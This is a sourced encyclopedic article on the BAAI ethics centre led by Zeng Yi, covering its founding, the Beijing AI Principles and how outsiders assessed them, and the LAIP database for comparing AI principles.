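# The BAAI Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development under Zeng Yi

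## The centre's founding at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that opened in November 2018, set up its Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development in 2019 and put Zeng Yi in charge. The centre was first called the Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety. Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), where he works on AI that imitates the brain. The centre is mentioned mostly in connection with the Beijing AI Principles, fifteen voluntary principles on AI research, use and governance published through BAAI on 25 May 2019.

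Throughout these years, Zeng has held several posts at once, at BAAI, at CASIA and on government and United Nations panels. Work by him and his colleagues often carries the name of one institution when another also contributed. Telling the institutions' roles apart takes some care and starts with understanding what BAAI is.

### BAAI and its backers

BAAI grew out of a city programme, the Beijing Zhiyuan Action Plan. ("Zhiyuan", roughly "source of intelligence", is also BAAI's short name in Chinese.) In 2017 the central government had published a national AI plan that set broad goals and left ministries and cities to decide how to meet them. Beijing's plan was one such attempt, according to *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) from DigiChina, a Stanford project that follows Chinese technology policy. No major public document came with the plan, but Xu Qiang, the head of the city's science and technology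 commission, listed four tasks: build an open-source AI ecosystem, construct a high-level joint laboratory, find and train talent, and make Beijing a global hub. DigiChina's summary includes "core basic ethics questions" in the laboratory's work, so ethics may have been in the plan from the start. But of the two joint laboratories BAAI opened in its first year, one worked on image recognition with the company Megvii and the other on dialogue systems with the retailer JD.

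Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, put BAAI's unveiling on 14 November 2018, at a technology-transfer convention, with the science minister and the mayor of Beijing looking on. It was the third institute of its kind in the city, after one for brain research and one for quantum information. Huang Tiejun, who headed the computer science department at Peking University, became its first dean and still held the post when the ethics centre opened. (Wang Zhongyuan had the job by June 2026, as 郑 (2026), in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*, reported.)

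Accounts differ slightly on who founded BAAI. DigiChina credits the science ministry and the Beijing city government. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, names the city's science commission and the government of Haidian, Beijing's university district, as founders and the ministry as a supporter. The Beijing Municipal Government also names the commission and the district, so that account is probably more exact. BAAI's members included Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as well as the companies Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi. Zeng's employer, CASIA, is an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so he came to BAAI from one of its member institutions.

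Most of the money came from the city. Huanqiu, the news site of the *Global Times* newspaper, reported that a deputy head of the science commission, speaking at a BAAI event in mid-April 2019, put the commission's support for 2018 and 2019 at a total of 340 million yuan, about 50 million US dollars at the time. Haidian gave office space and help under its policies for attracting talent. City officials class BAAI as a "new-type research and development institution", a category that Beijing created in 2018 with looser rules on staff and spending. It is not formally a government department. BAAI describes itself on a recruitment page as a non-profit research institute, and elsewhere as a "private non-profit organization", despite the city's funding.

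Much of that money was for people who already had jobs. BAAI's main programme, the Zhiyuan Scholars plan, aimed to support 300 AI researchers over three years with about 71,000 dollars a year each, by ChinAI's figure. With all 300 scholars, that would come to about 21 million dollars a year, a large part of what the city was paying in. The scholars chose their own projects, except for topics on an unpublished list, and the great majority came from universities and research institutes. Whatever a joint laboratory produced with BAAI's money belonged to the partner organisation that did the work. Nobody has described Zeng's terms at the ethics centre, and he does not appear in these accounts as a Zhiyuan scholar. But an institute that pays people at other institutions and lets them keep the results will tend to produce work with more than one owner.

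### Zeng Yi in 2019

Zeng had been at CASIA since 2012, according to *曾毅* on the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, which is a weak source. By 2019 he was deputy director of its centre for brain-inspired intelligence. His main project there was the Brain-inspired Cognitive Engine, a design for general-purpose AI built on spiking neural networks. Artificial neurons in these networks pass one another brief pulses, much as nerve cells do, instead of the continuous numbers used in ordinary networks. A September 2019 paper from this work described a drone that dodges sudden obstacles, using the brain's visual fear response as its model.

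According to the encyclopedia entry's statement of his research aims, the human brain is the only system so far that coordinates perception, reasoning, language and action and keeps working for decades, so copying its principles is an important route to human-level AI and eventually beyond it. Risk, safety and ethics need full attention, according to the same statement, so that brain-inspired AI develops in a way that is good for people. Zeng therefore came to ethics as someone trying to build brain-inspired AI, an unusual background for the head of an ethics centre.

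Zeng's directorship of the BAAI centre was one of at least six positions he held, and CASIA remained his main employer. A biography for a talk he gave in Tokyo on 9 December 2019, the University of Tokyo's *イ・ゼン教授講演会「中国のAI原則」* (2019), lists his other roles. He was a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sat on the science ministry's national committee for AI governance. He also co-directed ChinUK, a research centre that CASIA and the University of Cambridge had launched on 4 November, as the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019) records. He belonged to a World Health Organization expert group on AI in health and a World Economic Forum council on values and ethics, and was a fellow of the Berggruen Institute's China center from 2018 to 2020.

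### The date and the task

BAAI had founded the centre by 31 October 2019, though no exact date has been found. That day, Huang reviewed the institute's first year at the opening ceremony of its annual conference. The results he listed included the founding of an AI ethics and safety research centre and the release of the Beijing AI Principles, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019).

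The window for the centre's founding is probably narrower than a year. Huanqiu's long report on the April event covers BAAI's scholars, laboratories, datasets and budget but doesn't mention an ethics centre. This is only weak evidence that the centre did not yet exist, since the event was about the scholars and laboratories. DigiChina credits the centre with releasing the principles in May, which would mean that it existed by the 25th. However, DigiChina was writing eight months later and may have credited the centre with something that BAAI did as a whole. *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a page from Zeng's separate ethics centre at CASIA, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, lists Zeng "from Chinese Academy of Sciences" as lead drafter and BAAI as leader of the release, and does not mention the BAAI centre.

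*Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quoted "BAAI director Zeng Yi" on 26 May. Zeng never ran BAAI. Huang was its dean in April, in October and in the following January, and Zeng directed only the centre. The reporter most likely shortened Zeng's title at the centre, which would suggest that he already held it. Taken together, the evidence makes spring 2019 the best guess for the founding, with the centre in place by the time the principles came out or very soon after.

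DigiChina described the centre's task as exploring principles for ethics and for "safety or security" (the Chinese word *anquan* covers both), and then putting them into practice. Huang's review placed the centre under research on the risks and ethics of AI. No fuller charter is available. The task fits a gap that DigiChina saw at the time, when the national plan called for a first set of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025 but China had little established discussion of ethics and governance to draw them from.

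The centre's intended time horizon is less clear. Li Meng, the vice-minister of science, told the October conference that human-level AI was still fairly remote. Li warned against mistaking the future for the present and being frightened by it, but also asked for attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society. Zeng, the centre's director, did not think it too early to discuss human-level AI. Six weeks after the conference, he was in Tokyo discussing principles for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board or far exceeds them.

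BAAI housed one other centre, for open data, led by Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. Its jobs were to set standards for open data, research the technology for it, and build a platform for sharing it, all of which an outsider can check. BAAI had already released two datasets and planned fifteen over the next three years. Tang was also part of BAAI's management, as academic vice-dean. The data centre had a public unveiling at the October conference, with Xu and Huang beside Tang at the plaque. Apart from Xinhua's slip, no account gives Zeng a post in BAAI's management, and there is no record of a comparable ceremony for the ethics centre. But by then the ethics centre had a finished product with an international audience. Its subject also had one of the conference's nine specialist forums, the only one on ethics, safety and governance.

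Neither centre belonged to the four research programmes that made up BAAI's main scientific work: the mathematical foundations of AI, machine learning, chips and system design, and information retrieval.

### Three names

The centre has gone by three English names. "Ethics and Safety" is the earliest with firm dates. Huang used the Chinese form in October 2019, and the English form was used by the University of Tokyo in December and DigiChina in January 2020. Later biographies use "Ethics and Sustainable Development". A third name, "Ethics and Governance", was used alongside both.

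Most of the evidence is in undated biographies of Zeng, which can be dated only by the other posts they mention. One from GESDA, a science-diplomacy foundation in Geneva, uses the old name, "Ethics and Safety", but also lists Zeng as a member of UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics. UNESCO appointed that group in March 2020, so the old name was in use at least until then. A biography from LCFI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, calls Zeng "founding director" of the centre for "Ethics and Sustainable Development" and credits him with the Beijing principles on AI for children, which date from September 2020. The Carnegie Council's *Yi Zeng* gives the same title and centre name, and Baidu Baike gives the Chinese equivalent. The new name was therefore adopted after January 2020, and most likely after March. The LCFI biography shows that it was in use at some point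 after September, but not that the change was recent.

The phrase "Ethics and Governance" appears in the Berggruen Institute's profile *Yi Zeng*, which describes his fellowship year as upcoming and does not mention his UNESCO post, and in a similar biography from Tsinghua University. It also appears in TU Wien's *Yi Zeng*, which does mention the UNESCO post, so it was not an intermediate stage in the centre's naming. It may only have been a loose translation, but Zeng's centre at CASIA is called the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, so a reader who sees the phrase without an institution cannot tell which centre it means.

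Host institutions tend to reprint biographies they have on file, so an old name on an undated page proves little. Neither BAAI nor Zeng has publicly given a reason for the change.

A biography from April 2025, the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), lists him as a professor at CASIA and head of a newer safety institute in Beijing, but mentions no post at BAAI. His own homepage, BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, doesn't mention one either. There is no record of whether he left, whether someone succeeded him, or whether the centre stopped operating.

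### Size, and an outside opinion

Early accounts of the centre name only Zeng. They give no staff list or budget, and nothing suggests that it was ever a legal entity separate from BAAI. The only available figures cover the whole institute. In November 2021 the Beijing Municipal Government reported that BAAI's research team had more than 260 members, including 94 part-time scholars, and credited BAAI with contributing to over 1,470 papers and with 44 patents. It is unclear how many of those people or papers belonged to the ethics centre. It could have been a department of twenty or just a title used by Zeng and a few of his CASIA students, so the word "centre" may overstate what existed.

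Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, questioned what BAAI was contributing in the ChinAI issue on the October 2019 conference. Huang had presented Objects365, a collection of over 600,000 images with ten million labelled boxes around everyday things, as the world's largest dataset for object detection. Ding pointed out that the paper behind it came from Megvii, whose chief scientist was the supervising author, and that BAAI appeared in it only as one of three sources of support. He also asked why Megvii or JD would set up joint laboratories with BAAI instead of going straight to a university. His self-described cynical answer was that BAAI's contribution was largely public relations that let officials feel they were doing AI.

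He wrote, however, that he was not denying that BAAI did good work on ethics and safety, which an earlier issue of the newsletter had covered.

Later results weakened the doubts about technical research. By 2021 BAAI had more than 160 full-time research and engineering staff and had built Wudao, a language model on the trillion-parameter scale that the city government called China's first of that size. Ding's exception for ethics is harder to test, because it was a single sentence and the earlier issue he had in mind was about the Beijing AI Principles. In late 2019 the case for the centre rested almost entirely on that document.

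## The Beijing AI Principles and what outsiders made of them

The Beijing AI Principles consist of a preamble and fifteen paragraphs of one to three sentences each. Zeng led the drafting and BAAI led the release, but little else is publicly known about how the text was written. In an essay surveying Chinese AI ethics for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Danit Gal wrote that several kinds of stakeholders were consulted and that the science ministry gave its backing. No list of participants or earlier draft is available. In *Yi Zeng: promoting good governance of artificial intelligence*, an interview for the journal *National Science Review*, Jia (2020) introduced Zeng as having "jointly led" the work, so someone else presumably shared the lead.

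The centre's role in the principles is hard to determine. DigiChina credited it with releasing them. But four months after the release, *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cited them as the work of "BAAI et al.", although Zeng listed the centre among his affiliations on that paper. The safest attribution is to BAAI and its partners.

The endorsers at the launch were Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA and the Institute of Computing Technology) and an industry alliance called AITISA. Xinhua described the alliance as an "AI industrial league" involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. There is no evidence that any firm signed in its own name, although TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, later listed the three companies as endorsers. An endorsement by a trade alliance commits its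 members to less than signing themselves would. The universities and the Academy also belonged to BAAI, so much of the support came from its own members.

Sources also disagree about the date. Zeng's page at CASIA gives 25 May 2019, while New America's *Translation* (2019) and TechNode give 28 May. Xinhua reported the unveiling on 26 May, so the 28th cannot be the date of the first release. A reprint in a German data-protection journal, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), also gives the 28th, but its opening sentence is nearly identical to TechNode's and probably comes from the same source. The later date may come from the English-language coverage or from an online posting of the text. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) is dated 28 May but gives 25 May as the day of the unveiling.

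### The fifteen principles

The seven principles on research and development are the most conventional. Developers should benefit society and the environment, serve humanity and respect people's privacy, dignity, freedom and rights. They should think ahead about the harm their products could do, keep their systems robust and controllable, and make them as fair, transparent and traceable as possible. AI should benefit people its developers would otherwise overlook, and open platforms should prevent monopolies over data.

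Under the three principles on use, users should know enough about a system to avoid misusing it, and the people it affects should give informed consent and have access to training that helps them adapt. The five on governance cover jobs, cooperation, revising the rules as AI changes, writing more detailed guidelines for particular fields, and long-term risks.

Some of these go further than most such lists did in 2019. The consent principle calls for "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms" so that people can withdraw consent. But it applies "when unexpected circumstances occur", which does not clearly cover a person who changes their mind. Zeng and colleagues read it more broadly in their face recognition paper. They argued that people often don't understand the consent notices they accept and may change their minds later, so companies need working ways to erase data. Deleting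 a photograph from a database is easy, but a recognition model trained on it still carries its influence. In their view, the real bottleneck is removing that influence and retraining the model at the lowest possible cost. They cited the European Union's data protection law, in force since May 2018, for the same points, so revocable consent did not originate with the Beijing principles.

The Beijing AI Principles call for an "inclusive" attitude to AI's effects on employment, but also for caution in promoting applications that could have huge effects on it. They also encourage new kinds of work that combine people and AI. They do not specify who should be cautious or how large an effect would be too large, so a firm could automate an entire call centre and still claim to have been cautious.

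The Beijing AI Principles warn against a "malicious AI race" under the heading "Harmony and Cooperation", but do not define what makes a race malicious. As a remedy, they propose cooperation across disciplines, organisations and borders, including sharing experience of governance. Zeng (2021) later argued for this by analogy with neuroscience, where the International Brain Initiative coordinates national projects and helps them share resources, and called governance principles a bridge between countries. The analogy is limited because much less money and military advantage depends on brain research. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that warns of extinction from AI, quotes a similar warning from Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang in January 2025 about "reckless competition among countries", though nothing ties his speech to the Beijing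 text.

The same principle contains the document's only reference to "Optimizing Symbiosis". According to Gal, Zeng explained that the phrase refers to harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together instead of competing, and that it matters especially for how humans and machines interact. The document uses the phrase more narrowly, as the name of the philosophy with which organisations and countries should jointly deal with AI's effects. It mentions nature several times as something AI should benefit, but its research principles say that AI should serve humanity and conform to human values, which is an ordinary human-centred position.

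Zeng seems to have seen the difference too. In the slide deck *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) placed visions of AI on a scale from human-centric to "ecology/cosmos centric". The slide listed the Beijing principles and proposals from elsewhere as examples of AI for sustainable development, and showed AI for optimizing symbiosis as a separate vision. The phrase is better read as Zeng's own long-term philosophy than as a summary of the fifteen principles.

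The last principle encourages continuous research on the risks of "Augmented Intelligence", artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, along with "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. This was unusual for an institute with state backing in 2019, when a vice-minister of science was calling human-level AI remote. The principle is still mild, since it mentions no particular danger and recommends only research and planning. Zeng has since been much blunter. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term.

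### The OECD text and the national principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, announced its own AI principles on 22 May 2019, three days before BAAI. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) recorded in *From What to How*, a review of AI ethics tools, that the OECD's 36 members and six other countries had agreed to them. The principles consist of five recommendations to governments and five values, which are inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. The Beijing text covers all five values in some form. Its principle on jobs also corresponds to an OECD recommendation that governments prepare for changes in the labour market, but its warning about an AI race and its mention of superintelligence have no OECD counterpart. TechNode found the Beijing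 text more substantial than the OECD document, whose single-sentence principles it considered bland. However, 42 governments backed the OECD text, while BAAI had the backing of two universities, two research institutes and an alliance.

China's national text followed on 17 June, when a committee that the science ministry had set up in March issued eight Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the committee, and its seven members included Zeng, BAAI's dean Huang Tiejun, Yin Qi of the face recognition company Megvii and Zhou Bowen of JD. Technology Times quoted Zhang Xu, a ministry official, as saying that the text had gone through online suggestions, expert reviews and consultation. DigiChina's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, a full translation, allows a close comparison.

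| Subject | Beijing AI Principles | National Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Taking back consent | Revocation of data and services "when unexpected circumstances occur" | Better authorisation and revocation for personal data, with no such condition |
| Monopolies | Open platforms to avoid data and platform monopolies | Avoid the same monopolies and encourage orderly competition |
| Jobs | Caution about applications with huge effects on employment | No principle on jobs; help for disadvantaged groups to adapt |
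| Relations between countries | Avoid a "malicious AI race" | Dialogue with full respect for each country's principles and practices |
| Humans and machines | "Optimizing Symbiosis" | "Human-machine harmony" |
| Future AI | Research on the risks of general AI and superintelligence | Research on risks from "increasingly advanced AI" |

The national version is firmer on privacy and includes an accountability mechanism and a ban on using AI for illegal activities. It drops or softens the more speculative and politically awkward parts. The committee also made "safeguarding societal security" a premise of its first principle, a condition the Beijing AI Principles did not include.

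The overlap in people is the best evidence that either the Beijing or the national principles shaped the other. LCFI lists Zeng as leader of the Beijing drafting and one of the main drafters of the national principles, while the *National Science Review* interview describes him as jointly leading both. Some of the wording is also close. Both documents include "data and platform monopolies", and both end with research on future risks so that AI will always benefit society.

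But the direction of influence is unclear. According to New America, the science minister said in May that the committee was already working on its principles, so Zeng and Huang may just as easily have taken ideas from the committee to BAAI as from BAAI to the committee. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, which Huang co-wrote in 2020, presents the two sets of principles as separate documents. Shared authorship is enough to explain the similarities, and no drafter has publicly described one set as the basis of the other.

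Some web pages confuse the Beijing principles with the eight national ones, including any page that mentions "eight Beijing principles". You On AI Field Guide's *The Beijing AI Principles* dates its subject to 25 May but lists the national principles, and then bases an argument on harmony coming first. Harmony is twelfth in the Beijing text.

### Outside assessments

In an article from 31 May 2019, MIT Technology Review found the Beijing AI Principles remarkably similar to frameworks from Western companies and governments. The magazine acknowledged that readers could easily dismiss the language on privacy and freedom as disingenuous, but took it as a sign that Chinese policy circles were surprisingly willing to discuss these subjects. Morley and colleagues also found the content familiar when they matched the principles to a common framework of five ideas: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy,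 justice and explicability.

Gal, by contrast, called the text distinctive, above all for its harmony and long-term outlook. Morley and colleagues' comparison table covers only six of the seven principles in the research and development group, so it omits revocable consent, jobs, the AI race, symbiosis and superintelligence. Their finding of similarity is fair for the principles they compared, but they left out most of what Gal found distinctive.

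Gal overstated in calling the long-term outlook unique among global principles, since OpenAI's charter of April 2018 was entirely about artificial general intelligence. Gal was also an associate fellow of LCFI, Zeng's Cambridge partner in ChinUK. There is no sign that this affected the essay, but Gal was less of an outsider than the other assessors, and the account of symbiosis came from Zeng.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the principles were practical. Gal praised their "hands-on approach" and "action-oriented goals", while DigiChina called them "still vague" and TechNode said they lacked concrete steps for implementation. The text supports the critics, since it sets no deadlines and gives no organisation a task. By contrast, a draft pledge that a Chinese industry alliance published the same month, which Gal's essay also mentions, proposed ethical reviews and industry supervision.

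DigiChina nevertheless saw the principles as a possible guide to future Chinese regulation, since BAAI brought together academics, companies and the state. That forecast has not held up well. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published by MERICS, a German institute for research on China, called the national principles the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics at the time. One aim of a later national ethics code is to implement those national principles in detail, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

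Chinese rules have since moved from statements of values towards procedures. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and other departments released trial measures for the ethics review of AI, which B2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduced in machine translation. China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026) reported that a pilot programme had begun by late May. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes newer guidelines with nine principles that extend to AI agents and humanoid robots. None of these developments has a known link to the Beijing AI Principles. If BAAI's principles did influence regulation, it was most likely through Zeng's and Huang's seats on the national committee.

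No assessment of the principles themselves from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. The MIRI memo of April 2026 comes closest. It collects Chinese statements on AI governance since 2017 and quotes Zeng at length on extinction and superintelligence, but never mentions the Beijing AI Principles. Zeng's later warnings are evidently now better known abroad than the principles, which first made him known there.

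### Face recognition as a test

Morley and colleagues pointed out that principles of this kind have no legal grounding, so any country or company can drop one set for a more convenient one. A TechNode writer thought the drafters had probably acted in good faith but found the principles hard to take seriously alongside China's surveillance programmes and its research on using AI to identify people's ethnicity.

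On 9 October 2019 the United States put Megvii, a BAAI member and laboratory partner, on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations named. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named twenty police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies. The bureau said they were implicated in human rights abuses, including high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, but it published no evidence specific to Megvii.

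One well-known piece of evidence had already weakened. On 1 May 2019, Human Rights Watch linked Megvii to a police app used in Xinjiang. A month later it corrected its report to say that Megvii's code was in the app but did not work, according to FinanceAsia's *Megvii's IPO raises question*. It remained unclear how the code got there.

Megvii is also an imperfect test because it is not named among the endorsers and at least some of the conduct at issue came before the principles. The listing therefore can't show that Megvii broke a promise, but it does show how BAAI behaved when a member was accused of things its principles opposed. There is no record of a public response from BAAI or Zeng's centre. Later that month Huang presented Megvii's image collection at BAAI's annual conference, and in January 2020 DigiChina still counted the company among BAAI's backers.

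However, Zeng's group had criticised a Megvii product before the listing. Their September 2019 paper discussed a company demonstration, photographed at an event, of software that tracked how often pupils raised their hands or leaned over their desks. China Pharmaceutical University had also reportedly introduced face recognition to monitor attendance and behaviour. Zeng's group argued that emotions are too complex to read from points on a face, and that pupils would learn to act for the camera while teachers studied statistics instead of the children. They added that schools could use the same system to monitor teachers. They cited Confucius's rule against doing to others what you would not want done to yourself, and concluded that face and emotion recognition in classrooms "should not be supported".

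This is far more specific than anything in the fifteen principles, and it criticised a company with close ties to BAAI. It was also fairly safe, because the education ministry was already planning to curb the practice. The paper was more careful about policing. It listed tracking criminals among the technology's benefits and warned in general terms that badly run surveillance could threaten freedom. Its examples of police error came from Britain, where 2,297 of 2,470 matches in South Wales were false. The discussion never mentions Xinjiang, although the Human Rights Watch report had come out four months earlier.

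Zeng does not appear to have answered the surveillance criticism directly. When the principles came out, he told Xinhua that they expressed a position, a vision and a willingness to talk with the rest of the world, a more modest aim than controlling what companies do. The face recognition paper comes closest to a reply on enforcement. In it, he and his co-authors wrote that responsible use depends heavily on technical work as well as on principles and laws. They proposed more accurate and fairer models, better data security, revocable consent, learning from encrypted data, and risk evaluation throughout a product's life. They extended the argument to gait, iris and fingerprint recognition, which carry similar risks. These proposals are a good start on answering the complaint about vagueness, but they do little for someone whose government wants the surveillance, since a more accurate and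 secure system would also serve that government better.

There is no record that any endorser changed its practice because of the principles. Biometric Update's *Megvii commits to guard against weaponization of facial recognition technology* reported that Megvii had set up an AI ethics committee to advise its management. But the company announced the committee in an August 2019 filing for a stock-market listing, after the Xinjiang report had alarmed its investors, so investor concern is a likelier motive than the principles. Borak's *As with Google and Microsoft, facial recognition regulation is a hot topic* found Megvii and its rival SenseTime preparing for regulation and consumer pushback while avoiding the subject of state surveillance. Around the same time, the payment platform Alipay, an Alibaba affiliate, promised to collect only the minimum biometric data it needed, but nothing connects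 that promise to BAAI either. TechNode reported that in the month the principles were released, Alibaba was bringing its smart-city system to Shanghai, with 1,100 face recognition cameras.

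## The database of AI principles and the principles for children

In December 2018, five months before the Beijing AI Principles came out, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) presented LAIP, an online database and search tool for comparing AI principles from around the world, in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. They argued that no existing set of principles was complete and that nobody should simply adopt one. They said it would be better to link all the sets and see how they fill one another's gaps.

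All three worked at CASIA. Zeng also listed affiliations with the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Berggruen Institute's China centre. A research centre under the science ministry funded the work. BAAI had opened a month earlier, but the paper does not mention it, and BAAI's ethics centre did not yet exist.

There is little evidence of a later link with BAAI. In November 2020 Zeng showed the database in a slide deck that carried the names of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and BAAI. But the database's project page, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, belongs to his separate centre at CASIA, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, and in June 2019 TechNode had described the database as a project that Zeng started. No source says that BAAI paid for it or ran it. LAIP is best counted as CASIA work that Zeng also presented when speaking for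 BAAI.

### From keywords to coverage

The first version held 27 proposals, of which thirteen came from academia, non-profits and other non-governmental bodies, four from governments and ten from companies. Zeng and colleagues included documents that set out general principles, usually item by item, and left out technical standards and older rules for robots. From each document they extracted the main statements, usually the headings, with enough explanation to make them understandable. Only one of the 27 was Chinese, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which were hosted on the same CASIA web server as Zeng's homepage.

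They then chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and a single topic for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Each topic has keywords, which they also picked by hand. Fairness has "fairness", "justice", "bias", "discrimination" and "prejudice", while accountability has only "accountability" and "responsibility".

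A search for those exact words would miss a document that uses "fair" but never "fairness". To include related words, they used word2vec, a technique that turns each word into a long list of numbers (a vector) based on the words that often appear near it. Google had trained the vectors they used on news text. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Words that appear in the same kinds of sentence score close to 1, and unrelated words score near 0.

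For each keyword, the software ranked other words by this score. A person then read down the list to the first word whose meaning had obviously drifted from the keyword's, and discarded that word and everything below it. For "fairness" this left "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". Another reader might have stopped earlier or later, and the paper reports no test of how much that would change the results.

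A proposal's coverage is the share of the ten topics that it mentions, so one that mentions eight scores 80%. A single matching word anywhere in the extracted text counts as a mention. One proposal covered all ten topics. Zeng and colleagues also ranked proposals by how many keywords they used, which rewards detail. The two rankings mostly agreed, with eight of the top ten on keywords also in the top ten on topics. The software company SAP was an exception, coming tenth on keywords but only joint fourteenth on topics. Its principles concentrated on a few subjects and apparently skipped sharing, accountability and AGI. The Harmonious principles, by contrast, covered eight topics but gave little detail on any of them.

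### What the 27 proposals showed

Companies mentioned collaboration more than other publishers did, and privacy and security less. Zeng and colleagues speculated that companies may avoid privacy and security because these are sensitive subjects for them. Governments wrote more about security, but mentioned accountability significantly less than academic and non-profit bodies did.

The finding about governments and accountability is tentative at best, because the sample is small. It included four government documents, two of them from the same Japanese ministry. Also, if the researchers compared every pair of publisher types on every topic, they ran thirty tests, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant by chance.

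The paper ends with three recommendations. Academia and industry should pay more attention to safety, which the researchers thought governments had recognised but many AI companies had not taken seriously. Drafters of principles should plan for AGI and superintelligence, which most of the 27 proposals left out. Principles should also move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" design, which would treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

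The second recommendation follows from the counts, but the third does not, since none of the ten topics covers harmony. The third is a philosophical position the researchers already held, and it was already in the title of the only Chinese document in their sample, which came from their own institute. Both recommendations influenced the Beijing AI Principles, though the third appears there as little more than a phrase.

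### Scoring the Beijing AI Principles

The paper appeared too early to include a score for the Beijing AI Principles, but its table is easy to apply to them. The count below illustrates the method and is not a LAIP result. It uses the English text published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and starts with exact keyword matches.

| Topic | Exact keywords found |
|---|---|
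| Humanity | humanity, beneficial, well-being, dignity, freedom |
| Collaboration | cooperation |
| Sharing | share |
| Fairness | discrimination |
| Transparency | transparency |
| Privacy | privacy, informed |
| Security | security |
| Safety | safety, controllability |
| Accountability | none |
| AGI and superintelligence | AGI, superintelligence |

That makes nine topics out of ten, or 90%. The missing one is accountability, because the text has "accountable" and "responsible" but neither of the two nouns. Word expansion would almost certainly add both adjectives and bring the score to 100%. ("Almost certainly" because the paper prints the expanded lists only for "collaboration" and "fairness".)

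A perfect score can come partly from passing mentions. "Accountable" appears once, at the end of a list of qualities that ethical design "may include", and the wording does not require anyone to be accountable. A company that wrote "we accept no responsibility for accidents" would get the same credit for the topic as one that promised to pay for them. Keyword matching can also miss a topic that a document addresses. The warning about "increasingly advanced AI" in China's national principles contains none of the keywords for AGI, though it is plainly about the same worry.

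Zeng helped choose the ten topics and then led the drafting of the Beijing text, so the text was likely to cover most of them.

Zeng and colleagues knew about some of these problems. They warned that low coverage may reflect a different emphasis rather than a lack of thought. They also gave examples of words that mislead a search. "Race" can mean an arms race, which belongs under collaboration, or a person's race, which belongs under fairness. "Self-improvement" can refer to a danger in an advanced AI system or a duty of an AI researcher. "Transparency" may serve fairness in one document and safety in another, and its purpose is unstated in most documents.

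Reading the documents by hand reveals disagreements that look like agreement in a keyword count. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, coded 84 sets of guidelines and attached 3,457 labels to passages of text, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. They found responsibility or accountability in 60 of the 84, but the documents rarely defined either term and disagreed about who was responsible. Some named developers, while others named institutions or the industry. They also disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be held accountable as a person would be.

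The scores also depend on the choice of topics. In 2018 one proposal covered every topic on the list. By November 2020 Zeng was using a finer list and reported that no proposal covered more than 70% of it. The later figure supports his view that the proposals complete one another, but any proposal will have gaps if the topics are fine enough.

### Who has used the database

LAIP grew from 27 proposals to at least 76 by the end of October 2020. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) put the number at over 100, from governments, international organisations, research institutions and companies, including the Chinese firms Baidu and Tencent. Younas is a doctoral student of Zeng's, so this figure is close to self-reported.

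His paper is also the most ambitious use of LAIP so far. He took the database as evidence that cultures are converging on a shared AI ethics, and named ten recurring themes, including fairness, privacy, accountability and human dignity. But he drew them from what he called an "interpretive reading" of LAIP's keyword taxonomy, and didn't report how many documents contain each one. Zeng's group had put most of these themes into the taxonomy, so finding them there is little evidence of what the documents have in common.

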